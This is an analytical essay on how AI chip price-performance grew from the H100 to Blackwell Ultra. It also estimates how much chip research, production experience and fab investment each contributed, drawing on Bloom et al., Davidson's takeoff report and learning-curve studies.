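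Blackwell Ultra has two dies, compared with one in the H100. Each die is close to the largest size a lithography machine can print at once, so the silicon area roughly doubled. The number of transistors rose from 80 billion to 208 billion, or 1.3 times as many per die. Both chips use versions of TSMC's 5 nm technology, so the extra density came from refining a node rather than moving to a new one.

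At 8 bits, speed rose from 2 to 5 petaFLOP/s, a 2.5-fold gain from 2.6 times as many transistors, so each transistor did about 4% less 8-bit work. Switching to 4-bit numbers doubles the speed to 10 petaFLOP/s, the speed the original Blackwell chip achieved in 2024.

Blackwell Ultra gains the last factor of 1.5 with the same number of transistors on the same node. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, Nvidia redesigned the tensor cores around its 4-bit format and gave up performance in 8-bit integer and 64-bit arithmetic. 8-bit integer speed fell from 4.5 to 0.3 quadrillion operations a second. The chip also draws up to 1,400 watts, compared with 1,200 for the original Blackwell and 700 for the H100.

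The total gain is 2 × 1.3 × 0.96 × 2 × 1.5 = 7.5. On a log scale, the second die and the shorter format each account for about a third of the gain, the redesign for 4-bit arithmetic for a fifth, and denser transistors for an eighth.

Epoch AI's data imply that a GB300 GPU cost about 1.6 times as much as an H100 in late 2025, so a dollar bought about 1.24 times as much silicon. Multiplying the three terms of the equation gives 0.96 × 1.3 × 1.24 = 1.55, a 55% improvement in 8-bit speed per dollar. If only the newer chip uses 4-bit numbers, the improvement is 4.7-fold. Because both chips use the same generation of wafer, the extra silicon per dollar probably reflects Nvidia's pricing more than cheaper manufacturing.

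Work that depends on memory gained less than 7.5-fold. Memory bandwidth rose 2.4-fold, and 8-bit numbers take up 1.8 times as much space as numbers in the 4-bit format, so the chip can fetch about 4.3 times as many numbers per second.

### Which gains can continue

Number formats have the clearest limit. Nvidia has gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4, and only two more halvings are possible before each number is a single bit. If each halving doubled the speed, those two would give a factor of four. The saving in bits would be smaller in practice, because Nvidia's 4-bit format also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers. This brings each number to 4.5 bits, and at 2 bits the same scaling factor would be a larger share of the total.

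Loss of accuracy may stop number formats from shrinking sooner. NVIDIA says that moving to its 4-bit format often reduces accuracy by less than about 1%, but four bits can represent only 16 different values, and two bits only four. Dally hopes to reduce the rounding error of short numbers by spacing their values better. The worst rounding error is 33% for 4-bit whole numbers and 9% for 4-bit values spaced logarithmically. Better spacing could make very short formats usable, but it can't shorten them below one bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that formats will keep shrinking. They calculate that "Huang's law" implies growth of 138% a year, more than twice the 62% they find at a fixed 16 bits.

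Other design gains are also close to their limits. Overhead has fallen to about 16% of the energy used by Nvidia's 8-bit tensor-core instructions, so eliminating it would save at most that much. Sparsity doubles the H100's speed but raises Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit speed by only a third, from 15 to 20 petaFLOP/s. Nvidia can also remove 64-bit circuits to make room for AI arithmetic, but the gains from this will end once all those circuits are gone.

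| Source of gain | Dally's factor, K20X to H100 | Factor, H100 to GB300 | What it needs | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 2 | Design on an existing production line | Two more halvings at most |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | None visible | Design on an existing line | Nearly used up |
| Sparsity | 2 | Not counted | Design on an existing line, and suitable AI models | Only if models work with more zeros |
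| Giving up other arithmetic | Not separated | 1.5 | Design on an existing line | Until nothing is left to give up |
| Better transistors | 2.5 | 1.3 | New or refined nodes and tools | Yes, at rising cost |
| A second die | None | 2 | More silicon and advanced packaging | Yes, but buyers pay for the silicon |

Chip design can still improve in other ways. Dally's group built a test chip on a 5 nm process that performs 95.6 trillion operations a second per watt, about ten times the H100's figure. The comparison favours the test chip, which was tiny, ran at very low voltage and used 4-bit numbers, half of them zero. But it does suggest that transistors of this generation can do far more per watt than they do in the H100. *Defying Moore* makes a similar case with Galileo, a simulated 12 nm design that outperforms Nvidia's 7 nm and 5 nm chips by specialising more heavily in AI.

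Much of the remaining waste is in moving data. Reading a 32-bit number from off-chip memory takes 640 picojoules, while reading it from a small memory beside the arithmetic unit takes 5. A design that reuses numbers while they are in the nearby memory could save a lot of energy. This would improve the speed of real programs more than peak FLOP/s.

Adding dies is easy to repeat, but it improves price-performance only if a package with two dies costs less than twice as much as a package with one. Splitting a design into small dies can lower costs because a smaller share of them contain defects. It also lets a company such as AMD keep some components on older, cheaper nodes. Blackwell doesn't gain much in yield this way because each of its dies is about as large as a die can be. Joining them also adds packaging costs.

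### Testing a simple forecast

One informal forecast applies this kind of breakdown to a future without human-level AI before 2045. It predicts that operations per unit of silicon area would grow 1.25-fold a year and silicon area per dollar 1.1-fold. Together, these would improve price-performance 1.375-fold a year, doubling it every 2.2 years. The first figure is based on past growth in operations per area of about 1.35-fold a year at a fixed number format (1.25 from density and 1.1 from chip design), which the forecast assumes will slow somewhat.

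The table of nodes supports the figure for past density growth, showing an increase of 24% a year from 2016 to 2026. Density has grown more slowly since the H100, at roughly 20% a year. The step from 5 nm to 3 nm increases density by a factor of 1.57, and Blackwell's refinement of the 5 nm node increases it by a factor of 1.3. Together, they multiply density by about two over the four years from the H100 to Rubin.

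For operations per area to grow 25% a year, design would have to supply the remaining 4–5%. But 8-bit operations per transistor fell slightly between the H100 and Blackwell Ultra. That comparison covers only one generation, so it is weak evidence that design gains have stopped for good. A forecast of 25% a year is therefore possible but a little optimistic if the number format stays fixed.

The forecast for area per dollar is harder to defend. It relies on a one-off fourfold gain, spread over about two decades, as Nvidia's profit margin shrinks, plus roughly 5% a year from cheaper manufacturing. But wafer prices have risen, and if the area a dollar buys kept falling 9% a year while operations per area grew 25%, price-performance would grow only about 14% a year and take more than five years to double. A chipmaker could avoid the expensive wafers by staying on an older node, but it would give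 up the density growth that the forecast also depends on.

Transistors per dollar combines density and area, so it counts both the benefit of a new node and its cost. The cost of a transistor fell by a factor of about 2.2 between the P100, made at 16 nm, and the GB300, made at 5 nm. A dollar spent on a GB300 buys about 37 times as much performance as a dollar spent on a P100, after adjusting for number formats with fewer bits. Apart from any change in Nvidia's profit margin, the remaining factor of 17, about 37% a year, must have come from getting more work out of each transistor.

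If the cost of a transistor stays flat from now on, designers will have to keep up that 37% annual improvement to achieve the forecast growth. During the nine years in which they managed it, they introduced tensor cores and removed much of the chip's high-precision arithmetic.

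## Estimating what a doubling of research buys

To forecast what more research on chips would achieve, analysts estimate how much past increases in research improved price-performance. They express this as r, the number of times price-performance doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. The usual estimate is about 5, calculated by dividing the growth rate of price-performance by the growth rate of cumulative research input. Analysts can reasonably disagree about both rates, so plausible values of r range from about 3 to about 7.

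### The research equation

Most estimates start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. For hardware, the model is:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−β) × R^λ

H is hardware quality, here price-performance, and R is the research input in a given year. θ is a constant that analysts set so that the equation reproduces a known growth rate. β controls how much harder further progress becomes as hardware improves. λ, the parallelisation exponent, controls how much progress speeds up when more people do research at the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation to study progress in AI algorithms.

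This section uses continuously compounded (natural-log) growth rates, as the equation requires. Doubling every two years is therefore growth of 35% a year (ln 2 / 2), rather than the 41% given by annual compounding.

Suppose β is 0.2 and λ is 1. Each time H doubles, H^(−β) shrinks by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the industry needs about 15% more researchers to keep H growing at the same rate. After five doublings of H, it needs (2^0.2)^5, or twice as many. One doubling of research therefore supports five doublings of hardware quality, so r is 5.

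The general formula follows from assuming that hardware improves at a steady rate. The right-hand side of the equation must then stay constant, so H^β has to grow as fast as R^λ. If H grows at a rate g_H and R at a rate g_R, then H^β grows at β × g_H and R^λ grows at λ × g_R. Setting these equal gives:

r = g_H / g_R = λ / β

An analyst can therefore estimate r from two growth rates without knowing λ or β. However, historical growth rates give only the ratio of λ to β, not their separate values. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 gives an r of 5, and so does a λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.08. But if research input suddenly rose tenfold, the pace of progress would at first rise tenfold with a λ of 1 and only 2.5-fold with a λ of 0.4.

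Real research budgets don't grow steadily, but if λ is 1, integrating the equation over time removes the need to assume that they do. H is then proportional to cumulative research raised to the power 1/β, which is why the definition of r refers to cumulative research. After a long period of steady growth, yearly and cumulative research grow at the same rate, so either gives the same r.

### Counting the chip industry's research

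*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known data on chip research. The data start with the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment from around the world, including Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Samsung. They also cover early firms that few people remember now, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, because leaving those out would make research seem to have grown faster than it did.

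Conglomerates such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung also did research unrelated to chips, so Bloom and colleagues used patent records to estimate how much of these firms' research spending went to semiconductors.

They divided this spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives less weight to less able researchers, as long as firms pay them less. Dividing by GDP per person instead gave similar results.

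Research budgets also pay for equipment and materials. Bloom and colleagues argue that dividing these budgets by wages is still suitable, but the resulting measure combines thinking with physical experiments. An r of 5 describes what happened when both grew together. AI that supplied only the thinking would raise R by less than its output suggests.

By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. Bloom and colleagues took the improvement in chips from Moore's law, which has the number of transistors on a processor doubling every two years. They assumed this growth rate of 35% a year for the whole period rather than measuring it decade by decade. Research productivity, which is growth divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the final version, published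 in the *American Economic Review* in 2020.

### Harder to find, but still worth finding

Dividing 35% by 6.8% gives an r of about 5.1. Counting doublings gives the same answer, because density doubled 21.5 times over those 43 years while research effort doubled 4.2 times. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2. Bloom and colleagues also tried a λ of 3/4, which slows the fall in research productivity to 5.1% a year. With that λ, β is about 0.15 and r is still about 5.

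The return on research looks poor in percentage terms, because the same growth took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, so each new idea has to add more transistors than the last. By 2014, engineers were adding about three million times as many transistors to a leading chip each year as in 1971, or about 165,000 times as many per researcher. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their paper.

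Research produced much smaller gains in other fields than in chips. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.4 for US economy-wide productivity and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields, compared with 0.2 for chips. Taking r as 1/β, doubling research effort went with a 32-fold rise in transistor density but only a 23% rise in economy-wide productivity. Only one estimate in their summary, for cotton, has a lower β than chips. Research productivity fell quickly in chips mainly because research effort grew quickly, not because each improvement made the next one unusually difficult. The comparison favours chips, though, because doubling the number of transistors doesn't double a chip's economic value.

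Even a β of 0.2 slows progress considerably if research stops growing. The equation implies that if the industry had held research effort at its 1971 level, density would have been growing half as fast by about 1985, doubling every four years instead of every two. Cunningham and colleagues cite semiconductors as an industry where steady growth needs ever more research.

Nintil, a blog on science and technology, questions what the falling productivity means. Later problems are harder, but researchers also have better tools, and it isn't obvious why difficulty should grow faster than the tools improve. Nintil suggests that science may always have needed exponentially growing effort to make steady progress, in which case it was a mistake to expect constant research productivity. Bloom and colleagues mention another possibility, that established firms increasingly do research to defend their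 market position. If so, part of the 18-fold rise in research effort was never aimed at better chips, and the part that was aimed at them had a return above 5.

These explanations affect the interpretation of r more than its value. The calculation requires only the two growth rates, and it counts every gain over the period as a result of research, including any that came from production experience.

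### Davidson's estimate of 5.2

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) repeated the calculation with price-performance instead of transistor density. The report forecasts how long AI might take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, and faster hardware would shorten that time.

Davidson measured research input with one of Bloom and colleagues' narrower spending series, which includes toolmakers, and extended it beyond 2015 at its recent growth rate. He adjusted the spending for inflation instead of dividing it by wages, and added it up over time. He then divided the growth of price-performance by the growth of this cumulative total.

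| Hardware and period | r | Growth of price-performance, per year | Growth of cumulative research, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computers, 1970 to 2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| All computers, 2008 to 2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| All computers, 1970 to 2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| GPUs only, 2006 to 2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Davidson chose the GPU figure, 5.2, as his central estimate of the current return. Based on the other figures, the return could be as low as 4.3 if the slower progress of 2008–2018 is typical, or as high as 7.1 if the returns of earlier decades come back.

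The GPU row has the best price-performance data. It uses Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs, which found a doubling time of 2.46 years, equivalent to the 28% in the table. The study's 95% interval for the doubling time would put r between 4.7 and 5.7. The other rows depend on price-performance values for three years, 1970, 2008 and 2018, which Davidson took from an earlier AI forecast. If the 2008 value were twice the true value, actual growth from 2008 to 2018 would be 30% a year instead of 23%, and r would be 5.5 instead of 4.3.

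Davidson's estimate of 5.2 is very close to the 5.1 from Bloom and colleagues' data, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates use the same spending records. They are close because price-performance and research both grew about a fifth more slowly in Davidson's GPU calculation than density and research did in the earlier one, so the ratio hardly changed.

Using cumulative research instead of yearly spending also lowers the estimate of r. Davidson estimates that yearly spending grew only about 4% a year from 2000 to 2020, and dividing 28% by 4% would give an r of 7. Cumulative research grew faster because it still reflected the rapid increases of earlier decades. It is the better measure here because the equation relates hardware quality to all past research, and growth in yearly spending had slowed.

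Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, adopts Davidson's r of 5.2 and his range of 4.3 to 7.1, but in its simulation a sustained doubling of research spending leads to only 1.8 doublings of price-performance. GATE divides a λ of 0.4 by 5.2 to get a β of 0.0769, which it writes as φ. It then lowers the exponent on research spending to 0.14, on the assumption that extra money buys less than proportionally more research labour. The ratio of the two exponents is therefore 0.14 / 0.0769, or 1.8.

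That reduction looks like a mistake. Davidson measured research in dollars, so if spending grew faster than the labour it bought between 2006 and 2022, the 5.2 already includes the loss, and GATE deducts it a second time. GATE's forecasts should therefore respond much less to research spending than Davidson's, even though both cite the same estimate.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of model to several research sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Its forecasts depend on whether these links are strong enough to offset diminishing returns, so errors in measuring those returns matter more than in a model of a single industry.

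### Which research to count

An incomplete count of research can still give the right r, because a count that misses half of all research every year still grows at the right rate. The estimate is wrong when the share missed changes over time, as it did in an early draft of Bloom and colleagues' paper.

In that draft, dated January 2017, Bloom and colleagues reported that research effort had risen 78-fold since 1971, or 10.1% a year. With density growth still at 35%, r would be 3.5. The count left out AT&T, IBM, Toshiba, Hitachi and other large firms because Bloom and colleagues had not yet worked out how much of these firms' research concerned chips. They planned to use patents to estimate this.

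The firms missing from the draft did a larger share of chip research in the early years than later. Intel did 2.7% of all chip research in 1971 according to the draft, but only 0.4% according to the September 2017 version. If the figure for Intel's own research didn't change, the revised total is about seven times the draft's for 1971 but only about 1.6 times for 2014. The 78-fold rise in the draft therefore came mostly from undercounting early research, and the 18-fold rise is the better estimate.

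The revised paper also gives several alternative counts. The table adds the r that each implies if density grew 35% a year.

| Research counted | Rise, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: each firm's spending weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, with half weight for conglomerates and some newer firms | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
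| Broad, with half weight for conglomerates and some newer firms | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| January 2017 draft | 78-fold | 10.1% | 3.5 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The narrow count ignores most of Intel's later research, because semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010. Some of the excluded work, such as circuit design, probably made computing cheaper. On the other hand, counting only Intel's research exaggerates how much research grew, because Intel was a small company in 1971 and chips improved mostly thanks to research elsewhere. The plausible counts in the table give values of r from about 4.6 to 7.3.

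These counts cover companies but not universities or government laboratories. If their share of total research was larger in 1971 than in 2014, total research grew more slowly than company research, and r is higher than the table's estimates.

Nintil objects to combining such different businesses. Intel's budget is by far the largest in the data, so its choices strongly affect the total. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold and AMD's 2.4-fold, before adjusting for inflation. Yet from 2016 to 2020, AMD's chips became about six times as fast on a test of single tasks, while Intel's became 1.5 times as fast. Perhaps Intel had become worse at finding ideas, rather than ideas having become harder to find.

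The comparison is unfair to Intel, which both designed and made its chips. TSMC made AMD's, so AMD paid for manufacturing research through the price of its wafers rather than through its own research budget. Nintil also acknowledges that AMD may have benefited from Intel's discoveries. These are good reasons to add up the research of designers, chipmakers and toolmakers when estimating the return for the whole industry, since a new chip depends on all three.

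To separate manufacturing from design, Nintil recalculated research effort for TSMC and the toolmakers alone. Divided by wages, this effort rose 8.1-fold between 1995 and 2015. Nintil notes that the figure matches Bloom and colleagues' narrow estimate and concludes that their result holds. But their 8-fold rise took 43 years rather than 20, so research at the companies Nintil counted grew more than twice as fast, at about 10.5% a year, and r would be 3.3. This probably understates the return, because TSMC was a young company in 1995 and its research was growing from a small base. Even so, research on manufacturing may have had lower returns than chip research as a whole.

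Davidson considers whether to count research spending in a category larger or smaller than the semiconductor industry. Over long periods, chips depend on materials science and electronics, and he puts research spending on computing and electronics at about $400 billion a year, compared with about $80 billion for semiconductors. Over a few years, the much smaller amount that firms spend on designing AI chips may matter more. Nvidia's research budget grew about 14% a year after inflation from 2005 to 2021. Dividing the 28% growth in GPU price-performance by that 14% would give an r of only 2. That is too low, because Nvidia's GPUs also benefited from slower-growing research at TSMC and other suppliers, but it suggests why an industry-wide r can overstate the return to chip design alone.

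### Density as a stand-in for price-performance

Bloom and colleagues chose the transistor count because it is the original form of Moore's law, but price-performance also depends on what each transistor does and what it costs. Davidson's figures show price-performance growing 53% a year between 1970 and 2018, compared with 35% for density, partly because clock speeds also rose for much of that time. Dividing 53% by Bloom and colleagues' 6.8% would give an r of 7.8.

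More recently, between the 16 nm process of Nvidia's P100 and the 3 nm process of its Rubin, transistor density grew 21% a year, while transistors per dollar grew about 9%. If cumulative research kept growing at Davidson's 5.4%, r would be 3.9 for density but only 1.6 for transistors per dollar.

The estimate of r depends just as much on the measure of speed. For Nvidia's datacentre GPUs, the trends of Del Sozzo and colleagues imply growth of 34% a year in 16-bit speed per dollar and 8% in memory bandwidth per dollar, before inflation. With research growing at 5.4%, r would be 6.4 for arithmetic and 1.4 for memory bandwidth. An estimate of r applies only to the measure of hardware used to calculate it. Davidson's 5.2 is for peak 32-bit speed, so a forecaster who applies it to the speed of real AI programs assumes that memory and other components will improve equally fast.

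### Whether returns have fallen

In Davidson's figures, r falls from 7.1 before 2008 to 4.3 in the following decade. Over the same period, research growth fell from 8.5% to 5.4% a year and price-performance growth fell from 61% to 23%. If r had stayed at 7.1, price-performance growth would have fallen only to 38%. Slower research growth therefore accounts for about 60% of the slowdown and lower returns for the rest, though this split depends on the uncertain 2008 value.

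AI chips have improved faster since then. Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year for 2023–2025 is 40% on the log scale, well above the 28% in Davidson's GPU row. But research probably sped up too. If cumulative research grew 7.7% a year, r stayed at 5.2. If it grew 10%, r fell to 4, and if it grew 17%, r fell to 2.4.

Davidson's company figures suggest that research relevant to AI chips could plausibly have grown faster than 7.7% a year. From 2016 to 2021, research spending grew 19% a year at Nvidia and 17% at ASML, although only 4–5% at TSMC. These rates are for yearly budgets, and cumulative totals respond more slowly. Part of the 40% also came from buyers switching to better chips and from changes that designers can't repeat indefinitely, such as removing high-precision circuits. Returns have therefore probably fallen below 5.2, and for the next few years an r of 3 to 5 is easier to defend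 than a constant 5.2.

Physical limits should eventually lower returns further. Davidson's forecasting model assumes that r falls towards zero as hardware approaches those limits. GATE caps price-performance at about 100,000 times that of an H100 and multiplies growth by the fraction of that distance remaining on a log scale. The first tenfold improvement covers a fifth of the distance, so growth is then 20% lower than the research equation alone would predict.

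## Separating research from production experience and investment

The usual estimate of r, about 5, attributes every gain in price-performance to research. Chipmakers' cumulative output or their investment in fabs would fit the historical data about as well. Economists call this an identification problem, because the fit alone can't show which of these factors caused the gains.

Suppose that in a hypothetical industry, cumulative research doubles every ten years, cumulative output doubles every year and price-performance doubles every two years. The resulting 32-fold improvement per decade exactly matches a formula in which price-performance rises with the fifth power of cumulative research, but also one in which it rises with the square root of cumulative output. Formulas that combine the two fit equally well, provided that the exponents a on research and b on output satisfy a + 10b = 5,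 as a = 3 and b = 0.2 do.

The formulas give different predictions once research and output stop growing together. Suppose yearly research input jumps tenfold and then resumes its old growth, while output grows as before. In a normal decade the industry does as much research as in its whole earlier history, which doubles the total. In the decade after the jump it does ten times that much, so the total rises elevenfold. The table also shows the opposite case, in which output jumps tenfold while research grows as before.

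| Formula for price-performance | Gain in the past decade | Gain in the next decade with ten times the research | Gain in the next decade with ten times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only: R^5 | 32-fold | 161,000-fold | 32-fold |
| Mixture: R^3 × Q^0.2 | 32-fold | 5,300-fold | 51-fold |
| Experience only: Q^0.5 | 32-fold | 32-fold | 101-fold |

The three formulas give identical results for the past, but their results differ by a factor of 5,000 for a future in which only research speeds up. The largest figure isn't a forecast, since it ignores delays, physical limits and duplicated work. Adding factory investment as another variable would let even more combinations fit the past data.

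### Wright's law

The experience formula is a version of Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aircraft. Under this law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed share, called the learning rate, each time cumulative output doubles. Cost is proportional to Q^(−w), where Q is cumulative output, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−w). A w of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%, so if the millionth chip costs $10, the two-millionth costs $8 and the four-millionth $6.40.

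Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law against five other formulas on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, transistors and memory chips. They had 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each technology. For every year in a series, they fitted each formula to the earlier data only, predicted the later costs and measured the error. One rival formula was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production. Another used only the current year's production, so cost depends on the industry's scale and not on its experience.

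Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The formula based on current production did worse over short periods, which suggests that past output helps predict cost beyond what current output can. Nagy and colleagues explain why the two laws performed so similarly with an observation by an earlier researcher, Sahal. If cost falls at a steady rate m and cumulative output grows at a steady rate g, the data will fit both laws, with w equal to m/g. In the invented industry above, price-performance grows at 35% a year in natural logs and output at 69%, which gives the exponent of 0.5. Across the 62 technologies, the measured values of w were very close to m/g.

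They also tried a formula that used both time and cumulative output. It fitted the past data well but predicted so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. One would expect this when the two variables rise together, because small errors in the data then determine how much of the improvement the formula attributes to each.

None of the six formulas includes research spending. The study compared output and time as predictors of cost, and a firm that makes more chips usually does more research too. That Wright's law predicted costs narrowly better is therefore no evidence against research as the cause. A better test would need technologies whose output fell sharply, and Nagy and colleagues had few of those.

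### What chipmakers learn from production

Data on individual firms can better separate research from production experience, because firms make different amounts of the same product at the same time. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied 32 makers of DRAM memory chips from 1974 to 1992, using each firm's quarterly shipments of seven successive generations, from 4-kilobit to 16-megabit chips. They didn't have the firms' costs, so they inferred them from the market price and each firm's market share, assuming that firms with lower costs sell more.

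The learning rate averaged 20% and ranged from 10% to 27%. The learning comes mainly from improvements in yield. Early in a chip's life, as much as 90% of output may be faulty, and later that share can fall below 10%. Raising yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip to a ninth. At a 20% learning rate, that takes about ten doublings of cumulative output.

A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. But the rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, so firms learned more in total from their rivals' output than from their own. They learned as much from a chip made by a foreign rival as from one made by a domestic rival.

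Little of this experience helped with the next generation. Irwin and Klenow found that it helped substantially in only two of seven cases. Seven firms entered the market successfully at the 64-kilobit generation without having made the previous one, while five experienced firms left. Some of the newcomers may have gained experience in other ways, though. Japan's state-owned telephone company, for example, gave Japanese manufacturers designs and production methods for 64-kilobit chips.

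Other researchers have found that more experience carries over between technologies. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, describes learning between generations as pervasive in EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data without power. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used 2004–2019 data on foundries, which make chips for other companies. They estimate a learning rate of about 22% and find that a foundry's experience with one technology also helps it with others.

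The ceiling on yield matters more for the long-run trend than the dispute over carry-over. Suppose every generation of memory starts at 10% yield, ends at 90% and stores four times as many bits per chip as the one before. Learning cuts the cost of a chip to a ninth over each generation's life, so mature chips cost the same in both generations. A bit then costs a quarter as much in the newer one, entirely because of density. Larger sales may bring yield to 90% sooner, but they can't raise it much further.

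### How firm the learning rates are

The DRAM estimates share some of the weaknesses of the industry-wide curves. Irwin and Klenow had no data on research that firms did after production began, so their estimates count any savings from it as learning. They also re-estimated the rates with a time trend, which allows costs to fall for reasons unrelated to output. The average learning rate fell only from 20% to 18%, but the rate for the 1-megabit chip fell from 18% to 1%, and the rate for the 4-megabit chip rose from 19% to 32%. The 4-megabit result implies that the chip would have become steadily more expensive to make without learning, which is hard to believe. For these two chips, time and experience rose so closely together that the estimates can't separate their effects.

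Firms also make several products at once. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another analysis of DRAM makers, estimated less learning when it accounted for this. It also found that learning was strongest early in a product's life. A learning rate of 20% is therefore a reasonable central figure for a new chip, but probably too high for a mature one.

According to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998), the savings from production experience come from deliberate work to raise yields, not from volume alone. Better analysis could speed up part of that work, so AI might help engineers learn more from each wafer. They would still need wafers to study, and some of what they learn applies only to the plant where they learned it.

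A rough calculation shows how much of the improvement attributed to research could be due to production experience. Davidson's r of 5.2 is the ratio of annual growth in GPU price-performance (28%) to annual growth in cumulative research (5.4%). Suppose the cumulative number of GPUs sold grew 20% a year (an invented figure) and each doubling made them 20% cheaper indefinitely. Learning from production would then account for 0.32 × 20%, or 6.4 of the 28 percentage points, and the remaining 21.6 would give an r of 4.0. If cumulative sales grew 35% a year, r would be 3.1. Both calculations probably deduct too much, because yield has a ceiling and some learning is itself research.

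### What factories and equipment contribute

Besides increasing the number of chips, investment brings in new technology, because many manufacturing advances are built into machines that a chipmaker has to buy. Goldberg and colleagues put the cost of a fab at about $2 billion, but Bajarin estimates $28–30 billion for a large leading-edge one. Spread over five years of full production at 50,000 wafers a month, Bajarin's estimate adds $9,300–10,000 to the cost of each wafer, compared with about $5,300 at the 5 nm node.

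Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, shows how such costs enter the price of a transistor. Making a transistor costs the price of processing a square millimetre of silicon multiplied by the area the transistor occupies. Until the mid-1990s, a new node arrived about every three years and halved that area, while processing costs per unit of area stayed roughly constant. Transistors therefore became about 21% cheaper each year. When nodes began to arrive every two years, the same calculation gave an annual decline of almost 30%.

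Processing costs stayed flat partly because chipmakers occasionally moved to larger wafers. Many processing steps cost little more on a large wafer than on a small one, and Goldberg and colleagues estimate that larger wafers reduce the cost per die by about 30%. The last such move, to 300 mm wafers, came around 2002. Flamm reproduces Intel's published figures for the following years, with each quantity set to 1 at the start.

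| Year | Node | Processing cost per mm² | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2006 | 65 nm | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 2010 | 32 nm | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2014 | 14 nm | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The cost of a transistor fell ninefold in twelve years, or about 17% a year. If processing costs had stayed flat, it would have fallen about 23-fold. Intel had expected 450 mm wafers to bring costs down again at the 22 nm node, but the industry never adopted them. Larger wafers were an old and well-understood idea, but using them would have required a new generation of equipment throughout the fab, so this improvement did not stall for lack of ideas.

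Flamm doubts that Intel's numbers are true averages, because the area per transistor shrinks by exactly 38% at every node from 130 nm to 22 nm. Fabless companies also reported that their costs per transistor rose at the 20/22 nm node, while Intel's were still falling. Their costs include chip design and mask-making, which Intel's figures probably leave out.

### Dividing a price fall into quality, cost and profit

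Growth accounting divides an industry's output growth among the inputs economists can measure and attributes the rest to technology. For chips, economists have mostly divided up the fall in prices instead.

*Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe, 2005) splits the fall in Intel's processor prices from 1993 to 1999 into changes in quality, profit margins and manufacturing cost. A price index that follows each chip through its life fell by an average of 24.4% a quarter. The average price of the processors Intel sold fell by only 2.1% a quarter, because each time a chip became cheap, a better one replaced it at a high launch price. Aizcorbe treats the 22.3-point difference as improvement in quality. The remaining 2.1 points are the net effect of shrinking profit margins, which lowered the price by 5.8 points, and rising manufacturing cost per chip, which raised it by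 3.7.

Cost per chip rose over the whole period because new designs raised costs more than experience lowered them. By the end of the first Pentium generation, Intel could make a chip for less than half of what the earliest ones had cost, but the first Pentium II cost more than twice as much to make as the last of the original Pentiums. As with memory, experience made each generation cheaper to make, and the longer trend came from new generations.

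"Quality" in this calculation means whatever buyers would pay extra for. It includes faster designs and denser transistors, and denser transistors depend on both research and new tools. Aizcorbe's results therefore show that simple cost-cutting and falling margins weren't the main causes, but they can't show how much of the remaining 22.3 points came from research and how much from investment.

They also cover a period when processors were improving unusually quickly, and economists disagree about what came next. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) found that from 2004 to 2009 processor prices fell faster on their preferred performance-adjusted index than in the official statistics. Intel changed its pricing after 2006, keeping the price of each chip roughly constant over the chip's life, according to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*. An index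 that follows the prices of existing chips will then show little decline, even if every new chip is much better value than the last.

Flamm rejects the view that Intel's quality-adjusted prices kept falling at the same rate. He attributes that result to chip characteristics missing from the statistical model. In speed tests he cites, the performance of Intel's desktop processors grew 58–64% a year from 1995 to 2000, 33–34% from 2000 to 2004 and only 17–25% from 2005 to 2016. These tests are strong evidence that progress slowed, although they measure single tasks and so capture little of the benefit of extra cores in newer chips. The dispute matters for r because the contribution of technology is estimated as what remains after accounting for costs and margins, so any error in measuring quality produces an error of the same size in the apparent return to research.

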